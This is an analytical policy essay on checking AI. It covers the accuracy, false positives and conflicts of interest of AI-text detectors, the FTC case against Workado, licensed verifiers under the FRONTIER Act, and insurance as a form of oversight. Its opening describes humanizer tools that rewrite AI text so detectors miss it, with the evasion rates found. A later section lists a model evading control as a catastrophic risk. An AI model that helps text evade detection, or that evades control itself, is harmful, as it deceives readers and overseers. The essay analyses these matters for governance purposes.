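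A humanizer rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one called StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. A year later, Karr and colleagues ran AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, and both Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4%. A detector that resists one humanizer may therefore miss almost all text rewritten by another.

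Evading detection may also damage the text. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning. One political science abstract grew from 129 words to 311, with sentences averaging 62 words, and a supervisor might well notice that without any software. Indicator's attack on Pangram was even less practical for a student. After finding that rhyme and repetition caused the tool to make errors, Indicator got it to label AI text as human in 86% of 588 samples built to exploit such weaknesses. The tester was still "relatively impressed" with how well Pangram resisted attack.

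For universities, the more common problem is a student who writes a draft and asks an AI model to improve it. Karr and colleagues tested this by having a model edit real abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. They conclude that honest editing now carries a higher risk of punishment than cheating with a humanizer. The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors, since they told the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. But a university that permits such editing can't use the score to tell it apart from cheating.

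The study also found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent, unedited theology abstracts but 2% of chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. Undisclosed AI use seems a likelier explanation for most of the gap, because neither product flagged any abstract from 2013–15.

Two good detectors can also disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the Maryland study, ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled as AI-generated, and GPTZero labeled 108 of them as human. In EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text* (2026), Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, accepts that mixed text is a weakness and describes AI text with human revisions as the hardest kind to judge.

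### One false alarm in 10,000, many times over

Even a tiny error rate matters when a university checks the same person again and again. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepted Pangram's figure of 1 in 10,000 and supposed that a student hands in 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over a degree. Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, recounts the result, which is that 5% to 10% of students would face a false accusation at some point. If p is the false positive rate and n the number of pieces, the chance of at least one false flag is

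1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 pieces of honest writing, a student who submits 500 pieces has a 4.9% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, and a student who submits 1,000 has a 9.5% chance. At a university with 20,000 students, between about 1,000 and 1,900 honest students would be wrongly flagged before graduating.

The calculation assumes that errors fall on students at random. If a detector repeatedly misjudged the same few writing styles, fewer students would receive a false flag, but some would receive several. Isley and colleagues' data allow a rough check because each applicant submitted five essays. Among the 2022 applications, due the day after ChatGPT's release, Pangram labeled 2.8% of essays AI-written or mixed. If those errors were independent, 13.2% of applicants would have had at least one flagged essay, and the actual figure was 11.9%. The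 errors were only slightly concentrated, so Narayanan's assumption looks reasonable.

The rate of false flags also depends heavily on what a university counts as a flag. When Isley and colleagues counted only essays that Pangram labeled as fully AI-written, the share of applicants with a false flag fell from 11.9% to 0.5%.

The result also depends on the error rate. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a rate of 1 in 25,000 for academic essays, which would reduce the share of students affected to between 2% and 4%. The same page gives Turnitin's stated rate as 0.51%, at which 92% of students would get at least one false flag in 500 pieces of work. But Pangram says its tool is most reliable on texts of more than a few hundred words in full sentences, and much of what students hand in is shorter. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human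 passages under 50 words, depending on the genre.

If a detector wrongly flags a student's work, the flag need not lead to an accusation as long as the teacher looks for other evidence first. But teachers would still have to investigate every flagged student, and an honest student may have little evidence except drafts.

### What vendors advertise and what their terms allow

Pangram promises "99.9%+ Accuracy" and "3rd-Party Verified" results on its *AI Detector* page, citing researchers at the universities of Maryland and Chicago. The Chicago study, by Jabarian and Imas, supports the accuracy claim for text that is wholly human or wholly AI. The Maryland logo links to an early 2025 paper whose first author, Jenna Russell, later led the newspaper study. Her co-authors on the newspaper study included four Pangram employees, according to Requarth. A customer who reads "3rd-Party Verified" would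 probably want to know about that later collaboration, though it doesn't undermine the earlier paper.

Researchers also often depend on vendors for access. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free use of its software, and Pangram did the same for Karr and colleagues. Both studies disclose the help, and the second published results unfavorable to Pangram. Turnitin, whose detector is the one most likely to be used on a student's essay, declined to let Bloomberg test it.

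Detection companies are more cautious in their terms and documentation than in their advertisements. Turnitin warns on its website that its detector may be wrong and should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student", according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. Requarth quotes Originality.ai's terms, which forbid customers to use a result about a person "for any purpose that could have a legal or material impact" on them, including decisions about education and jobs. In its 2024 technical report, Pangram strongly discouraged using its classifier as the only means of judging academic integrity.

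This advice is statistically sound, but it also moves the blame for a false accusation from the company that made the error to the teacher who relied on it. Originality.ai's terms go further. If customers followed them, few schools or employers would have much reason to buy the product to check people's work.

Some universities have decided they can't use detectors safely. New York University has disabled Turnitin's AI detection, according to Requarth, who teaches there. The University of Texas at Austin prohibits the use of outside detectors to evaluate students' work and warns that staff who buy one themselves may be personally liable for damages.

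Where universities still use detection scores, other sellers profit from students' anxiety. *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) describes online sellers who charge a few dollars to run an essay through the proprietary tool the student's university uses. Students buy a report, edit the essay and repeat until the score looks safe. Moorhouse and Jia, who teach in Hong Kong, want detection vendors to cut off this trade. A vendor that fails to do so weakens the product universities pay for.

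### Selling the detector and the way around it

A detection company that builds no AI models may still have a conflict of interest. Some firms also sell a humanizer, so each flag, correct or not, creates a potential customer for it. Andy Betts describes an extreme case in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Detection False Economy* (2026). A detector he does not name scored one of his 2014 articles as 100% human and then offered to humanize it.

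Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold both an AI detector and tools for writing marketing copy with AI. Its advertising, reproduced in the FTC's *Complaint*, told customers to check their text and then use the company's paraphrasing tool "to fix it". In a later advertisement, Workado offered to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". It also presented false positives as a strength, claiming that the detector was so good that it would flag human writing if it sounded robotic. A company that also sells a tool for fixing flagged text has little reason to reduce false positives.

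The FTC's case against Workado was simpler. The company claimed that its detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and that it was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use but, according to the complaint, had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it only on research abstracts and ChatGPT's imitations of them, and put it online for free.

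In the students' own published tests, their model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text from outside academia was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI text. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said that the product "did no better than a coin toss" and gave its accuracy as 53%. Workado's claim was far from true, but the FTC's summary was misleading because it confused the detection rate with overall accuracy. If the 74.5% and 53.2% figures come from the same test and half of its texts were human, the model correctly cleared about 96% of human writing, while a coin toss would have cleared half.

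The FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Under the FTC's published terms, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file a compliance report after one year and in each of the next three years. Each breach could cost up to $53,088. CyberScoop quotes the letter to customers: "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) records that Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

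The case gives vendors a reason to test what they advertise, but it does not remove the conflict of interest, because the published terms do not stop Workado from selling detection and rewriting together. It also covers only Workado, although the law against deceptive claims applies to its competitors too.

Much larger companies have interests on both sides. *Businesses are declaring war on AI slop* (Birchall, 2026) reports that LinkedIn announced a crackdown on generic posts while putting a "rewrite with AI" button in the box where members write posts. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and also co-founded the company behind World, which scans people's irises so they can prove online that they are human. World checks people instead of text, so it doesn't compete directly with Pangram. But as OpenAI's models become better at passing for people, more websites will need a service like World's. Altman would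 gain from that even if the two companies never cooperated.

### The Pangram dispute

Pangram is a better test of the case for specialists than Workado because it sells no humanizer and has the best results in testing. It has also become powerful. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, writes that the tool has won credit for helping to end a lucrative book deal and for exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a novel that Pangram had flagged. According to Birchall, the novelist denied using AI directly and said an editor had added the machine-written passages, a dispute that a detector can't settle because even a correct flag doesn't show who added the text.

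Requarth accused Pangram of creating demand for its own product. Pangram employees had co-written the newspaper study, which named individual opinion writers in a public database. Spero, who calls himself a "slop janitor", then posted Pangram's results about journalists on social media and urged publishers to adopt strict AI policies. In one post he announced that Pangram had analyzed 871 articles by a Guardian staff member. Requarth argued that this contradicted the company's own advice against relying on the tool alone, and that frightened publishers and writers would become paying customers. Russell responded to such criticism by saying that the study reported trends and accused nobody.

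James Taranto of The Wall Street Journal reran three of the flagged opinion pieces through Pangram's website and got different results from those in the study's database. One changed from mixed to fully human, another from mixed to fully AI, and a third from AI to mixed. Requarth treated this as evidence of unreliability. A software update may explain at least some of the changes, since the study used version 2 of Pangram, but that doesn't help the writers much if the older verdicts are still listed next to their names.

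On April 17, 2026, after arguing with Spero online, reading the technical literature and calling independent computer scientists, Requarth added a correction at the top of the article. "I got this partly wrong," Requarth wrote, accepting that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text from major models, even in short passages, and that detection is useful for more than studying large groups. Requarth still objects that error rates measured by the company may not hold in everyday use, and that Spero benefits from a culture of public accusation. Later tests support both the concession and the first objection. Pangram's own paper gives a miss rate of 0.34%, according to Ronacher, while Epoch AI found 10% on imitations.

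Spero replies that the company understands what is at stake. In *America Has a Pangram Problem*, he said of labeling text as AI-generated, "The only reason we do so is because we're extremely confident." He told CJR that people distrust Pangram because a dozen earlier detectors were bad, and that he hopes it will encourage newsrooms to write guidelines on AI. Some attacks on the tool have also been weak. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) discusses a Pan African Review article that accused detectors of bias against African writers. A blogger ran 150 of the magazine's articles from before 2024 through Pangram, and it flagged none. The share it flagged rose sharply for articles from 2025 and 2026.

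Spero's confidence is reasonable for a long text that is either all human or all AI, but less so for an extract. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer recounts how a reader accused him of using AI because Pangram had rated one section of an old post as 100% AI-written with high confidence. He says that he never uses AI to write or edit. He paid for a Pangram license to check the whole post of about 5,000 words, and Pangram rated it as 100% human, again with high confidence.

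Substack announced a partnership with Pangram in the summer of 2026 that lets readers scan any post. Substack's writers did not choose the detector, just as students do not choose Turnitin. Pangram has a reason to avoid false positives, because it could lose the contract over a few notorious ones. But when only one writer knows that a result is wrong, the company loses very little and may even sell another license.

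## The case for licensed private verifiers hired by developers

Workado needed no license to sell its detector, and the FTC acted only after customers had paid for it. Supporters of licensed private verifiers want the government to vet sellers before they can sell, at least for checks on the safety of powerful AI systems.

AI companies usually know more about their systems than officials do, but they also want those systems to pass. A detailed technical rule may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes splitting the work. The government sets a safety standard in terms of outcomes, the developer builds the system, and a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) checks whether the system meets the standard. IVOs compete for developers' business, which should give them a reason to invent better and cheaper tests than a government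 agency would.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called an early version of the idea "regulatory markets". They proposed that governments make companies buy oversight from private regulators and license those regulators according to results. For self-driving cars, for example, a government could set a maximum number of deaths per million miles and require every carmaker to hire a licensed regulator. One regulator might rely on simulations and another on live data from the cars. A regulator would lose its license if the carmakers it oversaw kept exceeding the limit, so it would profit most from the cheapest method that kept deaths within the limit.

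The example works because road deaths are common enough to count, so a bad regulator would show up in the figures fairly soon. The AI disasters that worry this camp most are rare or have never happened, so a careless verifier could have a clean record for years.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed a voluntary version called private governance. A developer that opted in and earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Fathom's scheme is also voluntary and offers developers a trusted mark and a clearer legal position. A voluntary scheme has to reward developers enough to attract them, but generous legal protection makes a wrongly granted certificate more harmful, because someone injured by the system may lose the right to sue. The developers with the most to hide can also stay out. Hadfield and Clark's proposal would avoid that problem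 by requiring companies to take part.

Several of the advocates have a stake in the outcome. Clark's company would be among the developers hiring verifiers. Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, but it has spent two years developing the IVO model and would gain influence if governments adopted it. Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, have backed the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes audits of leading developers.

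### Four levels of assurance

A certificate is more useful if readers can tell how thoroughly the verifier checked. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which matches the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly vouch for a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and examines risks across the whole company. By level 4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important.

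The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders among them. It describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet technically or organizationally feasible. So even a careful audit today can't rule out deliberate deception by the company paying for it. Labeling the audit "level 1" rather than just "independently audited" would at least warn readers of this limit.

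Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, for example after an update. To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor. A new nonprofit would supervise the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit American public companies.

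The paper gives this camp only qualified support, because it treats payment by the developer as a problem and calls for urgent work on alternatives. Some of its co-authors work for organizations that could gain from its recommendations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems, and UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products. The paper notes that its authors don't all endorse every claim.

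### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of checker

The most detailed legal version of the idea is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It went to two House committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, pushed for a committee to amend and vote on it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The July provisions may therefore change, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

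Under the July text, every "large" developer must hire an auditor once a year to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. A "very large" developer must also hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Auditors and IVOs are subject to different rules, and some of those differences affect their incentives.

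| | Annual compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Who selects it | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
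| License | None, but the auditor must have shown competence | Required |
| Conflicts of interest | The bill bans mutual financial interests and pay that depends on results | Regulations will set the rules |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same time |
| Minimum frequency | Once a year | Every six months |
| Protection from lawsuits | None in the bill | Almost complete for catastrophic harm |

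Both groups must also have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The bill does not expressly prevent one firm from doing both jobs for the same developer.

The compliance audit has the clearer rules on money. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, such as shares, and it can't make any payment depend on what the auditor finds, such as a bonus for a clean report. An auditor may still hope that a clean report will win it next year's contract.

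The developer also has more control over this audit. It can restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to remove documents and require the work to take place on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the government. It must separately give the unredacted text of anything it redacts to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the official who would run the new system. Officials should therefore see the auditor's findings, but only after the developer has had time to prepare a response.

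An IVO has a stronger position. The developer must provide the information the IVO reasonably needs, and any security conditions must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer limits the IVO's access, the IVO must describe the limits in its report. The government gets the report when the developer does, so the developer can't withhold a bad result. The bill does not mention drafts, so the developer could still argue with the IVO over them.

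After an IVO reports, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems. The IVO then has a week to assess whether the fixes are adequate, and its opinion also goes to the Under Secretary. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can order the developer to suspend or restrict the model.

The conflict rules for IVOs are much less definite. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write them, and they must cover disclosure of funding and ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". It is unclear what that phrase will mean for an organization whose income comes from a few AI companies. The rules could extend the ban on result-dependent pay to IVOs, where it is arguably more important, but the July text does not require this.

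### What counts as safe enough

The government is meant to set the outcome and leave the method to verifiers. In the FRONTIER Act, the outcome is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning safeguards that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident of a listed kind causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The list includes help with building weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model evading control.

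This standard could be very permissive. Suppose a model is likely to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster. The expected loss is $2 billion, so on a simple calculation the benefits far exceed it. An IVO that wanted to please its client could also accept a high estimate of the benefits, and nobody could prove the estimate wrong before the report was due.

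Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a license. That freedom is central to the camp's case for private verifiers, because it lets a better test replace a worse one without a new law. But a developer could also compare the IVOs' methods before signing a contract and choose the IVO whose tests its model was most likely to pass. It couldn't collect several final IVO reports and hide the bad ones, since the government would receive them all.

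The Under Secretary could limit this by refusing weak methods and setting minimum requirements for assessments, as the bill provides. That would take staff who understand the tests, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises doubts about whether the office would have them. The July text creates the Under Secretary's post in its definitions section, with no budget for it. The fees developers pay would cover only the cost of keeping a register of them. A licensing office that can't judge the methods itself would have to rely on applicants' descriptions of them, so it would face the same shortage of expertise that private verifiers are supposed to solve.

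### Losing a license, and protection from lawsuits

An IVO must lose its license if the models it verified fail to reach the required level of safety. A finding of failure by the Under Secretary is enough, even if no disaster has occurred. The IVO can keep its license if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and can show that the developer failed to act on it.

This exception gives IVOs a reason to put problems in writing, even when the client would rather they didn't. It could also encourage too many warnings. An IVO that lists 80 possible weaknesses has a defense if any of them later causes trouble, but readers will struggle to find the few that matter. The requirement to recommend a suitable fix for each weakness should keep the lists shorter.

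Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. If a catastrophic risk from a model becomes reality, people who suffer losses can't sue an IVO that held a license when it assessed the model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, and the claimant must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost a billion dollars' worth of equipment to an AI-run cyberattack couldn't recover anything from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately hidden the danger. An IVO that followed all its obligations and the applicable regulations can't be guilty of willful misconduct.

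Some protection from liability is sensible because the bill deals with losses above $1 billion, and a single claim of that size would bankrupt most audit firms. Without it, few firms would enter the market, and those that did might refuse to work with the riskiest developers. A cap on damages would have addressed this while leaving the IVO something to lose. Because the FRONTIER Act removes most of the liability that might keep an IVO honest, it depends heavily on the government's ability to verify the IVO's work.

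The civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation apply to developers. An IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings would break the law, but the bill sets no fine for it. In practice, the government's main sanction against a bad IVO would be to revoke its license.

The bill also calls for the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report on the IVO market each year. The report must cover how many IVOs hold licenses, whether they can meet demand and what keeps competitors out. It must also evaluate the IVOs' independence from the AI industry and recommend ways to protect it. This would help Congress notice if one IVO were winning all the clients. But the report covers the market as a whole, so it may not reveal that an IVO was too lenient with a particular developer.

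### Connecticut's pilot and California's failed bill

States have considered smaller schemes. Connecticut's pilot allows for up to five verification organizations. Officials can closely examine the work of so few organizations and compare their judgments of similar systems. Five is still enough to give developers a choice, but if some specialize in different kinds of system, it is too few for competition to drive much innovation.

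California's SB 813, which failed, would have let private bodies certify AI models under state supervision. As first drafted in 2025, it offered certified developers extra protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. Like Ball's proposal, it used legal protection to attract developers. The FRONTIER Act instead requires very large developers to take part and gives the legal protection to the verifier.

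A certificate's value depends heavily on how courts treat it. Suppose a certified AI system gives a user dangerous advice, and the user's family sues the developer. If certification brings immunity, the case ends there. If it creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, the family can still win, but only with evidence strong enough to overcome it. A weaker rule would let the developer show the certificate to the jury, which would decide how much it proves. The more protection a certificate gives in court, the more developers will pay for one, and the more they will gain from finding a lenient verifier. Leaving the decision to the jury seems safer for a pilot, when nobody yet knows how good the certificates are.

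The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits and verification of catastrophic risks. A purely voluntary state scheme might survive, since it would impose no obligations. AVERI supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

### Can licensing offset the developer's power to choose?

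The main objection to this approach is that developers choose and pay the IVOs that assess them. An IVO that gives a harsh report may lose the client to one known to be more lenient. The July text doesn't set a minimum length for IVO contracts or require developers to explain why they changed IVOs. American public companies, by contrast, must disclose a change of auditor and any serious disagreements that came before it. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and "truly independent verification".

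Defenders reply that an IVO that goes easy on one client risks losing the license it needs to work for any of them. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, describes the aim as "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

A simple model shows when that reply works. Suppose an IVO has k equally profitable clients. Overlooking a serious weakness at one of them adds q to the yearly chance of losing its license, and reporting the weakness adds s to the chance that this client leaves. Losing the license costs the IVO all k clients, while a harsh report puts only one at risk. If the IVO cares only about profit and can't replace a client that leaves, it gains from leniency when

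s > kq

An IVO with ten clients and a q of 2% would gain only if a harsh report made the client at least 20 percentage points more likely to leave. With two clients, the threshold is 4 points. Such small client numbers are realistic. Scott Franklin, another sponsor, says in the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. If eight developers shared four IVOs, each IVO would have two clients on average.

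The model leaves out professional pride and the value of a good reputation outside this market, both of which favor honesty. It also omits the extra work an IVO might sell to a satisfied client, which favors leniency. Even so, it suggests that the government has to make detection much more likely for licensing to work in such a small market. At a q of 20%, an IVO with two clients would gain from leniency only if a harsh report raised the chance of losing the client by more than 40 percentage points.

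One provision of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary require a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and have a licensed IVO prepare it. If officials regularly gave that job to a rival, an IVO would know that a competitor might expose its mistakes. The rival would have a business reason to search thoroughly, though it might hold back if it hoped to win the same developer as a client. The bill sets no minimum number of these repeat assessments, so an Under Secretary with few staff or little interest might never order one.

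Employees could also expose a lenient IVO. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new system. The bill's confidential channel would let anyone report a serious safety incident, but an analyst whose boss had softened an assessment would often have no incident to report.

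Developers are becoming more open to outside verification. In September 2026, OpenAI said it backed parts of the bill, including independent audits, the first time it had supported a federal requirement of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI may truly want outside scrutiny, and a single national standard would also spare it from meeting different rules in each state. A developer that expects to be regulated has good reason to prefer rules that let it pick the verifier.

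Licensing could set a useful minimum standard, particularly by excluding firms with no relevant expertise. It is less likely to resolve the conflict of interest, because the verifier's income would still depend on the company it judges. The Under Secretary could instead assign an IVO to each developer and collect the fee through a levy. This would keep licensing, competing methods and industry funding, but developers could no longer choose their verifier. IVOs would then compete to satisfy the government and could write a harsh report without losing a client.

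## The case for insurers, buyers or public bodies paying instead

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Weil (2026) proposes making AI developers buy liability insurance and leaving the checking to their insurers, so that the checker loses money when the check is wrong. If a government instead assigned verifiers to developers and paid them through a levy, a verifier that missed a serious danger would still collect its fee. Others would have customers demand audits, or would ​have auditors paid from a common fund. Governments and donors already pay for some testing.

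### Insurers pay for their own mistakes

A liability insurer promises to pay for harm that its client causes. If it mistakes a reckless developer for a careful one, it charges too little and later pays the claims. If it exaggerates the danger, the developer can buy from a rival. Weil argues that these two pressures make accuracy profitable, whereas a verifier that depends on fees has more to gain from leniency. The insurer also has a reason to keep monitoring the developer, because it remains liable for as long as the policy runs, and it can require fixes before it renews cover. Officials would only set the minimum cover and check that the insurer could pay, which takes less technical knowledge than judging a verifier's methods.

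Supporters of licensed verifiers often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests, an arrangement that resembles developer-pays. Weil thinks this works because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn, so buyers want a mark they can trust. AI customers have a weaker interest in safety, because a model that breaks into a hospital's computers may harm neither its developer nor its user. A closer parallel is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The driver's insurer pays for injuries to pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys.

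The developer would still choose its insurer, though, and the cheapest policy may come from the insurer that is most optimistic about the risk. If an insurer underprices a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year, it has about a two-in-three chance of going 20 years without the disaster happening. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) mentions a similar worry that when harms take decades to appear, as with asbestos, underwriters may underprice policies to win business and leave the losses to their successors.

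### Why the size of the policy matters

Suppose the law requires $100 million of cover and an AI system causes a $10 billion loss, roughly what the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost worldwide according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). The insurer pays $100 million, or 1% of the harm, so it has a reason to price only that 1%.

If a $10 billion loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but an insurer covering only $100 million of it expects to pay $1 million. A safeguard that cost $5 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm. It would save the insurer just $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't offer a discount big enough to pay for it. With $2 billion of cover, the insurer would save $10 million and would gain by insisting on the safeguard.

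The developer remains liable for the other $9.9 billion, so a rich developer has its own reason to be careful. But outsiders would rely on the insurer's judgment, and the insurer has no more at stake above the cap than a paid auditor does. Weil accepts this and recommends that insurers disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, with public oversight of the most extreme risks.

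Weil also suggests making every leading developer pay part of the cost if any one of them causes a catastrophe, as American law does with nuclear reactors. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses, too. If one near miss in 20 led to a $10 billion disaster, a $500 million penalty for each near miss would make developers bear about the full expected cost. Weil adds that precautions against ordinary losses, such as tighter security and closer monitoring, would also make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which range from minor to catastrophic, but less so for help with a biological weapon, which may produce few small claims to learn from.

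Investors could provide some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined AI disaster happens. It estimates that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most 5% of a $10 billion loss. Each developer's interest rate would depend on an independent index of its safety. If developers hired whoever compiled that index, the bonds would have the same conflict of interest as the certificates.

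### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can make clients less careful because the insurer will pay for their mistakes, which is known as moral hazard. Trout asks when an insurer's checks outweigh this effect. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though other organizations funded the research.

According to Trout, how much insurers do to prevent harm depends on the client, the risk, the insurer and the market. Insurers work harder to prevent losses at a few large businesses than at thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers also do more to prevent harm if the law assigns liability clearly. If liability is unclear, hiring lawyers may reduce claims more cheaply than hiring engineers. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, insurers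 have supplied lawyers who stopped forensic firms from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence that could be used in a lawsuit. This made the client less likely to learn how the attack happened.

The insurers with the best record are specialists and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders). An insurer with little competition can invest more in safety research, because rivals can't copy the results and undercut its prices. Trout uses these findings to compare two ways of making AI insurance compulsory.

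| | Shallow mandate | Deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few leading developers |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, with catastrophes open to exclusion | Specific catastrophes that insurers can't exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Insurers with strong finances, but no such subsidiaries |
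| Insurer's share of a $10 billion loss | 1% | 20% |
| Result Trout expects | Insurers wait for claims data before studying the risk closely | A dedicated insurer studies the risk in advance |

The rule on subsidiaries is important because large companies such as Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through companies they own, and a developer that insured its AI risks this way would be checking itself.

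Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on what the inspectors find. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running one reactor, while the latest government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' estimate implied an incident every 4 years and the government's implied one every 200. The insurers' figure was about the right order of magnitude.

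Insurers did much worse with terrorism. After losing $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, they limited their cover or left the market. Trout concludes that insurers can price a known danger even with poor data, but not one they have failed to imagine. AI probably presents both kinds of danger, so Trout suggests requiring insurers to search systematically for new threats.

Trout's preferred insurer is a mutual owned by the AI developers. Each developer would have a reason to police the others because it would share their losses, and no single developer would control the board. But a mutual could also put its members' common interests ahead of everyone else's. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with its industry, so Trout warns that a single insurer could save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low. He would prefer strict liability, which makes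 a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was as careful as its rivals.

### Insurers are backing away from AI

For now, many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Companies including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press, which cites the Financial Times.

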